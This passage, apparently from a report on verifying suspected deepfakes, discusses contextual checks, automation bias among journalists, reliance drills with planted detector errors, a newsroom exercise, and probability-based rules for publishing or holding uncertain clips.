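Operators can check where a clip came from and whether it shows what people say it shows without finding the generator's mistakes. The café's own pictures of Netanyahu's visit, for example, would have been just as useful to PolitiFact if his video had been blurred or heavily compressed. Poor quality can mislead both a detector and an operator looking for visual flaws, so both may misjudge the same clip. Checking the clip against an independent photograph of the same event is less likely to fail for that reason.

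Participants in Chen and Goh's study already combined these kinds of evidence, but the study doesn't show which combination works best. They could tick visual, audio and knowledge cues, where knowledge included outside sources, prior knowledge and intuition. They used all three kinds in 80% of their judgements of fakes and 75% of those of real videos. People who used visual and knowledge cues without audio caught 95% of 39 fakes but accepted only half of 18 real videos, which suggests that they were inclined to call videos fake rather than good at telling them apart. Participants also ticked the cues after judging, so some may have decided that a video was fake and then looked for a flaw to justify the answer.

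Contextual checks take longer and sometimes find nothing. A private recording may have no other witness, as with the voice attributed to the Maryland school principal, and an adversary can create false accounts to support a fake. Participants in the training experiments had only the image or clip in front of them, so the results do not measure how much better they would have done by tracing its source. For an operator with limited training time, learning to find an original upload is probably a safer use of that time than memorising the flaws of current generators.

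### What pooled judgements add

A team can also ask several people to judge the same clip. Soprano and colleagues tested this by taking the majority answer of the ten people who judged each video and counting a tie as "authentic".

| | Individual answers | Majority of ten |
|---|---|---|
| Real videos flagged, both collections | 22.5% | 8.3% |
| Fakes missed, shorter clips | 54.7% | 72.2% |
| Fakes missed, longer clips | 36.7% | 44.4% |

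Voting reduced false alarms but increased the number of missed fakes. If ten people each independently have a 45% chance of catching a fake, at least six will catch it only 26% of the time. If each has a 60% chance, at least six will catch it 63% of the time. Voting therefore improves detection of fakes that most people can recognise and worsens detection of more convincing ones. The false-alarm figure is imprecise because each collection had only 12 real videos, and the majority wrongly flagged one in each.

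Soprano and colleagues also gave more weight to people who had answered other videos correctly. This cut the misses to 64% and 33%, but false alarms rose to 25% and 17%. The differences in overall accuracy were not significant, and each person had judged only four videos, which is very little evidence of reliability. A team could make a similar trade by acting on three or four votes out of ten instead of six. This lower threshold would often be better for choosing which clips to investigate further.

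People were also poor at identifying what was wrong with a clip. In the collection of longer videos, when they correctly flagged one in which only the sound was altered, they blamed only the picture 72% of the time and only the sound about 1% of the time. An operator who suspects a clip should therefore test both the voice and the picture, even if the problem seems to be in the face.

The Collab study tested a different way of pooling judgements. Ninety people spent seven days searching 240 videos, half of them fake, for suspicious ones. They drew a box around each possible flaw, named it and said how confident they were. In one group, the tool merged overlapping boxes and showed the result to the other members. A second group saw each person's boxes separately, and a third saw nobody else's.

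Zhang and colleagues measured performance with the F1 score, which combines the share of flags that are right with the share of fakes caught and has a maximum of 1. The scores were 0.883 with merged boxes, 0.849 with separate boxes and 0.795 without other people's boxes. Only the difference between the highest and lowest scores was statistically significant. Seeing where others had found flaws seems to have helped, but the evidence that merging the boxes adds anything is weak.

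People who saw merged boxes caught more fakes than people who saw no one else's boxes (90% instead of 82%), and a larger share of their flags was right (87% instead of 79%), so the improvement did not come from suspicion alone. These figures need some caution because the researchers counted a video as flagged only if the person was at least 80% confident, a cut-off they chose partly because it gave the highest F1 score. People who worked without others' boxes also annotated only 62 videos each on average, too few for one person to have caught 82% of all 120 fakes, so the scores must cover something other than each person's results on the full set.

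The study did not test participants without the tool afterwards, so it does not show that they had learned to detect fakes on their own. Because the marks are shared, an adversary could also join the group and draw attention to harmless details in a genuine video. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that coordinated groups could skew the annotations.

### Whether confidence tracks accuracy

Operators could use their confidence to decide when to seek more evidence if it were lower on the items they were likely to get wrong. Chen and Goh found no sign of this when they compared real videos with fakes. Average confidence was 3.57 out of 5 for real videos and 3.56 for fakes, although participants were less accurate on the fakes. Calibration error, calculated for each participant and then averaged, was 0.24 on real videos and 0.32 on fakes. However, those figures come from only two judgements per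 person for each type of video, and the errors were almost equal (0.13 and 0.14) when the researchers combined everyone's answers.

Confidence is also an unreliable way to choose the best judge in a team. In *Fooling the Mind Twice*, more confident participants tended to be more accurate on the first collection (correlation 0.36), but the second showed no clear relationship (0.09). Participants gave one confidence rating per collection after seeing all the videos twice, so the results do not show whether they could tell their better answers from their worse ones.

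Training can change confidence and skill at different rates. Specific DFAT lessons raised average confidence from 3.41 to 3.78 out of 5 as accuracy improved. Among those who returned after five months, confidence fell from 3.67 to 3.41, although their accuracy held up. In the Collab study, people who did not see others' boxes were the most confident, at 93% on average, but had the lowest F1 score, while those with merged boxes averaged 87% confidence and had the highest F1 score.

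## Rehearsing for detector failure

A journalist may know that a detector often misjudges blurred clips and still accept its result for a blurred clip ten minutes before a bulletin. In the training experiments, participants judged images or clips with nobody waiting for the answer. At work, a journalist has to remember the detector's weakness while answering messages and watching rivals publish. Using the detector is also faster than contacting a witness, because it responds in seconds and a witness may not return a call for hours.

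The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* reports that people, experts and beginners alike, check an automated system less when other tasks compete for their attention. It also concludes that simple practice does not fix this, and that neither training nor instructions can prevent automation bias. That may be too pessimistic, since one of the experiments described below did reduce one kind of mistake, but it is a good reason to test what operators do as well as what they know.

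A rehearsal is a practice case whose answer the trainer already knows. Operators decide under time pressure and soon find out whether they were right, whereas in daily work this feedback often comes late or never. The trainer can also include fakes that the detector missed, which operators otherwise seldom learn about.

### Breaking news as a role-playing game

In *Dungeons & Deepfakes* (2024), Sohrawardi, Wu and colleagues studied how journalists use a detector when a story is breaking. They modelled the sessions on the role-playing game Dungeons & Dragons, in which the consequences of each action shape the player's next choice. Twenty-four US journalists decided how to check videos in breaking-news scenarios and whether to publish. They could use DeFake, a detector the researchers had built for journalists.

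Scott Morgan, a radio reporter, played an early version during the 2020 US election campaign and described it in South Carolina Public Radio's *Deepfakes*. In his first scenario, he was an editor at a large news agency, and a colleague showed him a tweet from Elon Musk's verified account announcing that Musk was leaving Tesla. Morgan couldn't reach anyone at the company's front office, and an acquaintance who worked there knew nothing about it. The supposed successor's account had posted only one tweet. The announcement, which had a video attached, had drawn 3,000 views in 15 minutes. Throughout, Morgan could publish the story as real, publish it as fake, or publish nothing.

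Morgan held the story and told readers on Twitter that the agency had not verified it. Someone then tweeted from Musk's account that it had been hacked, and Tesla's shares fell 5%. Morgan still hadn't spoken to anyone who could confirm the hack, but under pressure from the game's designer he agreed to publish a story about it. The hack turned out to be real, though Morgan was unhappy about relying on a guess. He pointed out that a clever troll could learn to exploit this pressure to act.

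The 24 journalists in the study usually began with traditional methods, such as contacting established sources, according to the University of Mississippi's *Researchers Study How Deepfake Detection Tools Influence Journalists*. They tended to turn to the detector when they ran into obstacles, including a lack of time. This order gives journalists a chance to form their own view first, but they then consult the detector when they have little other evidence to set against a wrong verdict.

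Journalists checked videos more thoroughly when a story could have a large social or political impact. That is a sensible use of limited time, but it leaves smaller stories more exposed to a detector's mistakes. The fake recording of the Maryland school principal was a local story, but it led to death threats.

A few journalists relied too much on the detector, especially when its result matched their first impression. Such agreement is some evidence, but it is easy to overrate. In the earlier example of a moderator reviewing flagged clips, 30% of the clips that both the moderator and the detector suspected of being fake were real, even though their errors were unrelated. In Morgan's other two scenarios, he already found the circumstances odd, and DeFake rated the videos as probably fake. He was right both times, but a wrong result that matched his suspicion would have felt just as convincing.

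A study of 24 people can't show how common this over-reliance is among journalists. The game may also have made the participants more careful than usual. Morgan admitted it was easier to be suspicious when he knew the designer would try to trick him.

Sohrawardi also ran sessions with journalists in Bangladesh. Across the two countries, people's use of the detector depended on time pressure, the story's impact and whether anyone had explicitly raised a suspicion about the video. The sessions revealed automation bias and *confirmation bias*, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. By the end of 2025, he had developed the role-play into a teaching prototype with AI-generated scenarios. A small pilot of its feasibility, usability and educational potential found it workable but in need of refinement. The pilot does not show whether people who train this way make better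 decisions afterwards.

### Planting wrong answers

Employers could run such tests on their own staff. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (Hunter, Moulange and colleagues, 2024) proposes exercises in which an investigator deliberately worsens an AI system's output and checks whether the user follows it. The paper defines a person as *over-reliant* if they try to follow AI advice on a problem that they would solve better alone. By this definition, a journalist who trusts a detector that wrongly clears a fake is not over-reliant if the fake would have fooled them anyway. A drill therefore needs some measure of how people perform without the detector.

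The investigator can edit the output by hand or instruct a language model to make mistakes. For example, Hunter and colleagues told GPT-4o Mini to give a false but convincing answer to a question about a patient's heart sounds. The model named the wrong heart condition and gave a short, plausible explanation, although it typically answered correctly without the instruction. A newsroom could use the same method to test staff who ask a chatbot whether a picture is fake.

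A planted mistake should be serious enough to matter without being obvious. An unannounced drill during normal work shows more accurately how people behave, but a separate training system is safer. Hunter and colleagues favour caution where decisions are hard to reverse or time is short, and they rule out live drills entirely in nuclear command. By that reasoning, a newsroom should not plant errors in its live system, because it can't fully withdraw a false story once people have shared it.

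After the drill, the investigator checks whether it caused any harm and discusses the results with the participants. Those who missed the mistake get a warning first, and a training course only if they keep relying too much on the AI. If many participants missed it, the organisation may need to change its procedures. In one hypothetical example, an AI drafts doctors' replies to patients, and about one draft in 1,000 contains a planted medical error. The software stops doctors from sending these drafts.

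In a published proposal, Hunter and colleagues suggest testing the idea on about 150 medical students, who would each answer 50 to 100 difficult questions in an hour. One group would work alone, a second would have an AI's help, and a third would have the same help with one or two planted errors, plus feedback on whether they had noticed them. If the drill worked, the third group would follow less bad advice than the second without getting more questions wrong overall.

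The closest established practice to rehearsing for detector failure may be the phishing simulation, in which a company sends its employees fake scam emails to see who falls for them. The comparison is imperfect because employees should reject every scam email, whereas operators should accept many of a detector's verdicts. A drill that contains only wrong verdicts would reward operators for ignoring the detector.

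### What people learn from an induced failure

Experiments in simulated industrial control rooms offer better evidence about whether experiencing a failure changes behaviour. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey had 24 people run a simulated process while handling several other tasks. An automated aid raised an alarm when a fault occurred and diagnosed it. During training, some participants saw the aid miss faults, while others only heard that it might fail.

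Participants who had experienced misses became less complacent about the alarms. They also made fewer *omission errors*, in which a person fails to respond to a problem because the automation did not report it. But the experience did not make them check the aid's diagnoses more carefully or reduce their *commission errors*, in which a person acts on wrong advice. With only 24 participants, the experiment could have been too small to detect a modest improvement. Still, it suggests that people can learn to guard against one kind of failure without becoming more careful about another.

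An operator who publishes a fake because the detector raised no alarm makes something like an omission error, while rejecting an authentic video because of a false flag is a commission error. A newsroom that rehearsed only missed fakes might therefore leave its staff as vulnerable to false flags as before. The comparison is inexact because many detectors explicitly report clips as authentic, and an operator who accepts such a report when it is wrong is also acting on wrong advice.

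In *Misuse of automation*, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey varied how long people worked with a similar aid before it failed and whether they had already experienced a failure. Failures affected participants more than periods when the aid worked properly. One planted failure may therefore have an effect that weeks of trouble-free work would not, so rehearsal seems worthwhile, though operators could also overreact to the failure.

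Practising without the detector is not a substitute for practising with one that gives wrong results. In another control-room simulation, participants got used to an aid that was always right. The aid then became unavailable to one group and gave the other a wrong diagnosis. Both groups did worse, but accuracy fell much more in the group given the wrong diagnosis.

### Planted images at airport security

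Airports have planted test items in screeners' real work for decades. Their X-ray machines use *threat image projection*, which inserts a stored image of a weapon or another prohibited item into the image of a passenger's bag. Screeners get a message when they find or miss a planted item. They also get one when they raise an alarm on a bag that has no planted item, so they know to treat that alarm as real.

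UK regulations provide for planting threat images in the screening of cabin baggage. In *Aviation Security Performance Improvement Using Threat Image Projection (TIP)*, the defence company QinetiQ lists better motivation and vigilance among the benefits, but it has a commercial interest because it has supported the UK programme for over 20 years. The planted images also let airports measure how many threats screeners find, which they could hardly do with real threats alone. The EU allows screeners to inspect X-ray images for only 20 minutes at a time, although there is little evidence about how their performance changes over that period. *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* therefore used results from planted images to study how performance changes over a shift.

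Screeners find a smaller share of threats when threats are rare, because they become more inclined to answer "no threat". Signal detection theory shows how large this effect can be. The operator in the earlier example who improved after a course caught 70% of fakes and wrongly flagged 20% of real clips, which gives a *d′* of 1.37. Suppose the operator then works through a queue with few fakes and becomes reluctant to flag anything, so that only 5% of real clips get a flag. If *d′* stays the same, then

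*z*(*H*) = 1.37 − 1.64 = −0.27

and *H*, the share of fakes caught, is about 39%. The operator is just as good at telling fakes from real clips but now misses 61% of the fakes instead of 30%.

That shift can be reasonable. In the moderation team's queue of 100 fakes and 1,900 real clips, it would raise the operator's overall accuracy from about 80% to 92%. It becomes a problem when a missed fake does much more harm than a false alarm. Planted items make fakes more common, so they should encourage moderators to flag more clips, but some of the extra flags will be false alarms.

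A moderation team could plant known fakes when it audits clips that its detector has cleared. In the original example, 10 of the 1,815 cleared clips were fake, so a moderator who rechecked 200 of them would see about one fake. Adding ten known fakes that the detector had also cleared would raise this to about 11 in 210, or 5%. The software could reveal each planted fake after the moderator's decision, but it would have to keep decisions about planted clips from affecting real accounts. The team would also have to exclude these clips from its estimate of how many fakes the detector misses.

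Ten clips are too few to judge an individual moderator. One who finds six of the ten could have a true detection rate anywhere from about 26% to 88%. Research on airport screening recommends combining data before assessing screeners. A moderation team would also need to combine results from several months or several people.

### A newsroom drill

Most newsrooms check far fewer clips than a moderation team, so a separate exercise would suit them better. Suppose a newsroom runs a drill for 20 journalists and editors, who each work alone for two hours. They receive six items, some before they have had time to resolve the earlier ones. Trainers play the witnesses, press officers and impatient editors.

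| Item | Truth | Detector's "AI" score | Other evidence available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blurred video of a police charge | Authentic | 88% | The witness's original file |
| Re-posted video of a mayor resigning | Fake | 6% | The mayor's office and footage of the real speech |
| Photograph of a burning refinery | Fake | 94% | Pictures of the site taken that hour |
| Recording of a minister's speech | Authentic | 9% | A broadcaster's copy |
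| Photograph of a flooded street | Authentic, but three years old | 4% | An earlier post of the same picture |
| Video of a prisoner's confession | Unknown | 55% | Nothing conclusive |

The detector is wrong about the first two items in the drill. The newsroom found both errors when it tested the detector on its own material, and it saved the results. Real errors are better than an invented score because staff who know the detector well might recognise a result it would never produce. Saving the results also lets the newsroom use them in the drill even if an update has since corrected the errors.

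The flooded street tests whether staff treat a detector's clearance as confirmation of the story. Felix Chen, in a guide to verification tools on a Princeton University blog, treats checking for manipulation and confirming the story as separate steps. The prisoner's confession is included because real cases sometimes have no answer, and staff should be able to say so.

For each of the first four items, half the staff see the detector's result and the other half find the detector unavailable. The groups swap between items, so everyone works both with and without it. The next table shows one possible set of results.

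| Item | Right decisions without the detector | Right decisions with it |
|---|---|---|
| Authentic video, wrongly flagged | 8 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Fake video, wrongly cleared | 7 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Fake photograph, correctly flagged | 6 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Authentic recording, correctly cleared | 8 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

The wrong verdicts reduced the number of right decisions by six, and the correct verdicts increased it by four. Half of the verdicts on these items are wrong by design, and a useful detector would be wrong much less often on ordinary material, so this result does not mean that the newsroom would do better without the detector.

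The sample is also small. Staff made 9 of 20 decisions correctly with the wrong verdicts and 15 of 20 without them. If the verdicts had no effect, a gap at least that large would still occur about one time in ten. The newsroom should therefore not rank its staff on these results or claim to have measured their over-reliance precisely.

The newsroom can learn more from how people reached their decisions. The software records each person's first judgement, when they opened the detector's result, what they checked afterwards and how long they took. If most people who rejected the police video never asked the witness for the original file, the newsroom could require staff to ask for it before they reject an eyewitness video. If they obtained the file and still sided with the detector, that rule would not help, and the trainer would need to find out why they gave the score more weight than the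 file.

Several safeguards keep the fakes from spreading outside the drill. The drill runs on a closed copy of the newsroom's system that can't publish, send messages or export files, and every screen shows a notice that this is an exercise. The people in the fake videos are actors who have agreed to appear. Staff may call only the trainers, so nobody alarms a real mayor's office. An editor outside the drill handles real news and can stop the exercise if a major story breaks. The trainers delete all copies from the training system afterwards.

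The debrief starts on the same day, while people still remember their reasoning. The trainer reveals the truth about each item, and participants explain what convinced them. The group spends as much time on the detector's two correct verdicts as on its two wrong ones, because anyone who wrongly overruled the detector should learn from that too. The group then agrees on any changes to its procedure. Some months later, the newsroom runs a shorter drill with new items and different detector errors to see whether anything has improved.

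### Distrust, anxiety and narrow lessons

With a 45-minute debrief, the drill would take 55 hours of staff time, and the trainers would need many more hours to prepare it. A small newsroom might manage only two items in half an hour. The detector should then be right about one and wrong about the other, because a drill can make people distrust a detector that usually helps them.

Berger and colleagues' formula shows how that distrust could lower a person's accuracy after advice. As before, the person is right 66% of the time alone. When the detector disagrees, they accept 34% of its correct verdicts and 20% of its wrong ones. After a successful drill, they might still accept 34% of the correct verdicts but only 10% of the wrong ones. A drill that only makes them more sceptical might halve both rates, to 17% and 10%.

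| | Detector right 80% of the time | Detector right 55% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Before the drill | 73% | 66% |
| Rejects more wrong verdicts only | 74% | 69% |
| Rejects more verdicts of both kinds | 69% | 66% |

With the better detector, general scepticism lowers accuracy by more than the successful drill raises it. Both halve the number of wrong verdicts the person accepts, so a newsroom that counted only those would see the same improvement. To notice the loss of accuracy, it would also need to count how often people rejected correct verdicts.

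The distrust can spread to authentic media. In *Testing Human Ability To Detect Deepfake Images of Human Faces* (2022), people who received advice on spotting fakes did better on deepfakes and worse on real photographs, much like those who took the general lesson on GPT-5 faces. In another experiment, with 951 participants in Germany, people who had just learned that a clip was a deepfake found media less credible. Revealing the fakes in a debrief could have the same effect on journalists.

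Drills can also damage morale. Hunter and colleagues warn that employees may become anxious if they think their employer could trick them at any moment, and that some may switch to AI tools the organisation doesn't monitor. Announcing the drill in advance would reduce the anxiety but make the drill less realistic. A newsroom that used the results to discipline staff would give them a reason to hide mistakes, including those with real stories.

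Bahner and colleagues' experiment suggests that people may learn only the failure they rehearsed. Staff who have seen a detector wrongly flag a blurred video may become careful with blurred videos but still accept a wrong score for a sharp one. The follow-up drill should therefore use errors that staff have not met before, such as the detector missing an edit to a small part of a photograph. If staff do well only on errors like those in the first drill, the newsroom has no reason to expect them to cope with an adversary who has found a new weakness.

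## Deciding what to do when the answer stays uncertain

Staff in the newsroom drill could not resolve the case of the prisoner's confession, and some real cases also stay unresolved. *Residual uncertainty* is the doubt that remains after an operator has made every available check. The operator still has to decide what to do with the item, and waiting has consequences too, because a genuine recording of a crime may be of little use by the time somebody confirms it.

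### The cost of each mistake

Suppose an editor must either publish a clip as real or hold it. Publishing is a mistake if the clip is fake, and holding is a mistake if it is real. Let *p* be the chance that the clip is fake, C(fake) the cost of publishing a fake, and C(delay) the cost of holding a real clip. On average, publishing costs *p* × C(fake) and holding costs (1 − *p*) × C(delay). Publishing is the cheaper choice only if

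*p* < C(delay) / (C(delay) + C(fake))

If publishing a fake is 20 times as bad as holding a real clip, holding is the better choice once the probability that the clip is fake exceeds 1/21, or 4.8%. That limit would be 50% if the two mistakes were equally bad, and about 1% if publishing a fake were 100 times as bad. The editor only needs to estimate this ratio, not put a sum of money on either mistake.

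The ratio is a judgement about harm, and reasonable people can disagree about it. In the case of the Maryland principal, C(fake) included death threats against a man who had not made the remarks in the recording. If the recording had been real, C(delay) would have included the extra weeks that pupils would have spent under a racist principal.

Deadlines also change the ratio. If an election is tomorrow and delay becomes five times as harmful, the limit rises from 4.8% to 20%. An adversary can exploit this by releasing a fake the night before the vote. But a fake published that night also does more damage, because nobody has time to correct it. An editor who raises C(delay) because of an election should therefore usually raise C(fake) as well.

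A moderator deciding whether to remove a post has different harms to compare. If removing a genuine post is three times as bad as leaving up a fake, removal does less expected harm only when *p* is above 3/4. A post with a 40% chance of being fake would therefore stay up, perhaps with a label, although the editor in the earlier example would not publish the same clip.

### Combining a suspicion with a detector's result

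To apply the rule, an operator needs an estimate of *p* that takes the detector's result into account. The *likelihood ratio* of a piece of evidence is the probability of seeing it if the item is fake, divided by the probability of seeing it if the item is real. A ratio of 1 leaves *p* unchanged, and a ratio below 1 lowers it. The operator starts with the odds that the item is fake, *p*/(1 − *p*), and multiplies them by the likelihood ratio. To turn the new odds *o* back into a probability, they calculate *o*/(1 + *o*).

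In a hypothetical case, a newsroom receives a video of a port official taking a bribe. Before any test, the editor thinks there is a 30% chance that it is fake, so the odds are 0.30/0.70, or 0.43. The newsroom's detector, which catches 90% of fakes and wrongly flags 5% of real clips, clears the video. Since it clears 10% of fakes and 95% of real clips, the likelihood ratio is 0.10/0.95, or 0.105. Multiplying the odds by this ratio gives 0.045, so *p*, the probability that the video is fake, falls to 4.3%. This is just below the limit of 4.8%, so the editor can publish.

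Now suppose adversaries have learned to evade the detector, cutting its catch rate to 45%. It then clears 55% of fakes, so the likelihood ratio is 0.55/0.95, or 0.58. This makes *p* 19.9%, so the editor should hold the video.

More evidence can change that decision. A reporter finds harbour camera footage that matches the video, and the editor judges such a match to be ten times more likely if the video is real than if it is fake. The likelihood ratio is therefore 0.1, *p* falls to 2.4%, and the editor can publish despite the weakened detector. A match only five times more likely for a real video would have been just enough to allow publication.

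These results depend on the starting estimate of 30%, which was a guess. If the editor had started with anything above about 32%, the right decision would have been to hold the video even with the better detector. When such a small change reverses the decision, the editor should look for more evidence before relying on the calculation.

An organisation's own records are the best source for the starting figure. Full Fact's *What's the harm?* (2026) reports that AI-generated false content makes up nearly a quarter of what the charity checks. But fact-checkers look for suspicious claims, so a quarter would be much too high for pictures from a newsroom's regular photographers.

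### When a check is not independent

The editor could multiply the two likelihood ratios because the harbour footage was independent of the detector. Many checks are less independent. Suppose the reporter instead phones a witness whose number came from the person who sent the video. Suppose also that witnesses normally confirm 80% of real videos and 8% of fakes, which again gives a ratio of 0.1. Someone who has taken the trouble to evade a detector may also have arranged a false witness. If they manage this for 40% of their fakes, the ratio is 0.40/0.80, or 0.5, and *p* falls only to 11.0%.

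| Evidence | Likelihood ratio | Chance of a fake | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | – | 30% | Hold |
| Cleared by a detector that catches 90% | 0.105 | 4.3% | Publish |
| Cleared by a detector that catches 45% | 0.58 | 19.9% | Hold |
| The same clearance and matching harbour footage | 0.58 × 0.1 | 2.4% | Publish |
| The same clearance and a witness the sender supplied | 0.58 × 0.5 | 11.0% | Hold |
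| The same clearance and a "witness" who only saw the video online | 0.58 × 1 | 19.9% | Hold |

The last row of the table resembles a case from Bolivia. In May 2026, at least 23 accounts of media outlets and journalists shared a video as news. In it, former president Evo Morales learned during a live broadcast that police were nearby, and his supporters were called to protect him. Bolivia Verifica's *Un video antiguo de Evo Morales circuló como reciente* (2026) traced the clip to 36 minutes into a two-hour programme from October 2024. When the fact-checkers contacted some of the outlets, several said they had taken the video from other media. An editor who counted each of the 23 posts as a separate confirmation might have had only one or two independent sources. A detector would not have helped, because the footage was authentic.

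A detector's result can also influence later checks. In the role-playing study of journalists, according to a finding quoted in CJR, a detector's response sometimes changed how participants saw their earlier and later steps, and could make them suspicious of other characters in the scenario. A colleague who compares landmarks without knowing the detector's score will therefore provide more independent evidence than one who has seen it.

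A failed check is also evidence. If an independent witness would confirm 80% of real videos and 8% of fakes, a failure to confirm is 4.6 times as likely for a fake as for a real video, and would raise *p* from 19.9% to 53%. If a reporter calls five people and tells the editor only about the one who confirmed the story, the video will seem much safer to the editor than it is.

### Evidence the adversary does not control

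The most useful evidence is something the maker of a fake could not have prepared. In *How to think about deepfakes and emerging manipulation technologies*, Gregory advises journalists to establish the source, date, time and motive behind a clip, search for other versions of its frames, and compare landmarks with street-level images of the same place. He also tells them to contact the people shown, who may have concrete information for or against the clip. This advice dates from about 2020 and remains useful because it doesn't depend on the flaws of a particular generator.

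A sensible first step is to ask the person who first posted the clip for the original file and for anything else recorded on the same device that day. The operator can then check the place and look for other recordings of the event. anlen and Wojciak add satellite images, witness testimony and *chronolocation*, which means using clues such as shadows to work out when someone recorded a scene. Each check adds something that an adversary would have to fake consistently with the rest.

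Leaked phone calls are much harder to verify, because they contain no landmarks or shadows and searching for earlier copies rarely helps. anlen and Wojciak acknowledge that a detector's result may then have to be the main evidence. However, these recordings often have the noise, compression and unfamiliar accents that detectors handle badly.

Experts can compare the voice in a suspicious recording with authentic samples of the supposed speaker. In a case involving the Bolivian businessman Marcelo Claure, a team of experts also made an AI imitation of his voice and compared it with the recording. *Five Things 2025 Taught Us About AI Deception and Detection* (Wojciak and anlen, 2025) describes this as very informative but notes that it requires advanced expertise and enough authentic speech, which may not exist for less prominent people.

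### Holding an item

If *p* stays above the limit, the operator should hold the item and write down what would change that decision. An editor might note that the bribery video can run if the original file arrives or a second camera shows the same scene, and set a time to review the decision. Without such a note, staff can easily lower their standard as rivals start to publish.

Holds can last a long time. The Maryland recording spread in January 2024, and the county executive spoke about its fabrication at a news conference on 25 April. Few local newsrooms could have stayed silent for three months about a scandal the whole community was discussing.

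The effect of a hold also depends on the job. A newsroom can keep a clip from its audience by holding it, but people will go on sharing a clip that is already in circulation while a fact-checker works on it. Full Fact asks the people who posted a suspicious picture how they made it, never relies on SynthID alone, and publishes any doubts that remain.

For a platform, holding usually means leaving a post up while moderators investigate. Platforms can sometimes act on an account's behaviour without deciding whether each image is authentic. Full Fact's *Revealed* examined 11 Facebook accounts that posted invented, mostly heart-warming stories about British politicians, usually with AI images. After Full Fact contacted Meta, the company removed the last six for breaking its rules on harmful misinformation and inauthentic behaviour. In guidance to the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation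 decisions, WITNESS's *Public Comment on the Role of Generative AI in Elections* (2026) similarly argues that platforms should look for coordinated networks as well as label individual items.

Forensic analysts can decline to give an opinion if a file's quality is too poor, which an editor facing a deadline may find frustrating but should accept. Otherwise, they could report a likelihood ratio and let the court or editor, who knows the rest of the evidence, judge how likely the file is to be fake. Courts may also need more than an authentic file. In Infobae's *Confirma 99% de autenticidad del audio en el que Cerimedo habla* (2026), a Bolivian constitutional lawyer says that leaked recordings have political but not judicial value until there are formal proceedings, and that other evidence must corroborate them.

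### Escalating to the Deepfakes Rapid Response Force

An operator without forensic training can pass a difficult case to specialists. Journalists, fact-checkers and civil society groups can refer suspicious media to the Deepfakes Rapid Response Force, which WITNESS launched in March 2023. WITNESS connects them with experts in media forensics and AI-generated images, video and sound. According to WITNESS's *Our Work on AI*, the Force focuses on content that could contribute to violence or affect democracy and human rights.

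In the Deepfakes Rapid Response Force's pilot, about 40 experts from research and business analysed dozens of clips, and six high-impact cases were chosen for deeper investigation, GIJN reported. The Force's *Expression of interest*, a form for prospective contributors and experts, describes its cases as some of the most difficult and states that members use their independent judgement. An organisation should therefore expect more inconclusive answers from the Force than from its own routine checks.

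WITNESS turns the experts' technical findings into plain language for the people who referred the case. It explains how the experts reached their result and what might have affected it, especially when tools conflict. Recordings from Nigeria, Uganda and Venezuela were of such low quality that the results were inconclusive. Some experts have told WITNESS that they did not know the local language well enough to spot a detector's mistakes, so they had to rely on the tools alone.

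The experts can use their knowledge to correct a detector's result. In Georgia, a detector flagged a video that the authorities had presented as evidence against protesters. The experts found that it had reacted to ordinary edits, namely blurred areas and a red circle marking an important detail. In Ghana, the experts found that their own detector had wrongly flagged a recording of the president.

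In 2025, the Force worked on another recording of Evo Morales, an alleged WhatsApp conversation in which he planned to disrupt Bolivia's elections. The experts received only a recording of the leaked file played on another device. Wojciak and anlen report that a native Spanish linguist identified speech rhythms and grammatical features that helped confirm a supposed recording of Morales, presumably this one, as authentic. A detector trained mostly on English could not have provided that evidence.

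Most of what is known about the Force comes from WITNESS, which runs it. The published cases show how experts deal with poor-quality files and conflicting tools, but they are too few and too selective to show how often the experts are wrong. Partners should treat an opinion from the Force as strong evidence but still check the source and location themselves.

### What "inconclusive" should say

An accurate finding can become misleading when others repeat it. In October 2026, Bolivian media published a recording of two men planning to use public money to capture Morales. The voices were attributed to Mauricio Zamora, the public works minister, and Fernando Cerimedo, a former presidential adviser. Zamora called the recording a joke. Bolivia Verifica tested fragments of it with two detectors. Undetectable.ai rated the first 30 seconds 99% likely to be human, and a classifier from ElevenLabs,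 which sells synthetic voices, found only a 2% match with artificial patterns in another fragment.

Infobae reported the detection result as confirmation that the recording had "99% authenticity". But the score was based on less than a tenth of the recording, which lasts five minutes and 20 seconds, and measured only whether the voices were human, so two impersonators could have received the same score. Bolpress' *Bolivia Verifica desmiente a Zamora* (2026) called the conversation real in its headline, but explained further down that the detectors could not identify the speakers or rule out cuts.

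Operators can reduce this confusion by checking separately whether AI generated any part of the file, whether anyone cut or rearranged it, who is speaking, when and where it was recorded, and whether the caption describes it correctly. In a Georgian case about a leaked call, fact-checkers asked the Force whether AI had made the recording, whether it was authentic, and whether the speaker was the archimandrite named in it. A negative result on the first question would not have answered the other two.

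A report is more useful when it addresses separately whether a recording was made with AI and whether it was edited, instead of giving a single verdict. Ground News' *Camacho's Audio Criticizing Doria Medina Has No Traces of Ai* reports that two teams of experts found no AI in a recording of a Bolivian governor but did find possible editing. Asia News Network's *Deepfake videos raise concern in India ahead of general election* describes a 2023 case from the Indian state of Tamil Nadu, where a politician called two leaked recordings deepfakes. Experts judged the second authentic but thought someone might have tampered with the first, so one verdict for both would have been wrong.

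The same approach works for edited photographs. After someone lightened a billboard behind the Scottish politician John Swinney in a photograph, distortions in the picture led people to suspect that it was entirely AI-generated. Full Fact's *From AI videos to dodgy bar charts* (2026) reported that the photograph showed a real event and that Swinney's party said it had edited the picture quickly. Readers told only that the picture had been edited might have concluded that the event never happened.

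If the result is inconclusive, the operator should explain what prevented an answer and what could still provide one. For example:

> We could not establish whether AI made or altered this recording. We tested a noisy copy from a messaging app, and our tools are unreliable on copies like this. We have asked for the original file. Our result is not evidence that the recording is fake, and it does not confirm who is speaking.

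The last sentence of this example matters because, without it, people tend to interpret an uncertain result according to what they already believe. Google's "Unsure" verdict on SynthID lacks this kind of reassurance. Its message suggests a very small AI edit or tampering, but not a false alarm on a genuine picture.

A bare percentage is a poor way to report an uncertain result. Fact-checkers have told WITNESS that confidence scores are hard to interpret, and their readers will probably find them harder. An operator who publishes a number should also say what the detector tested for and which part of the file the number covers.

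### People who dismiss real evidence as fake

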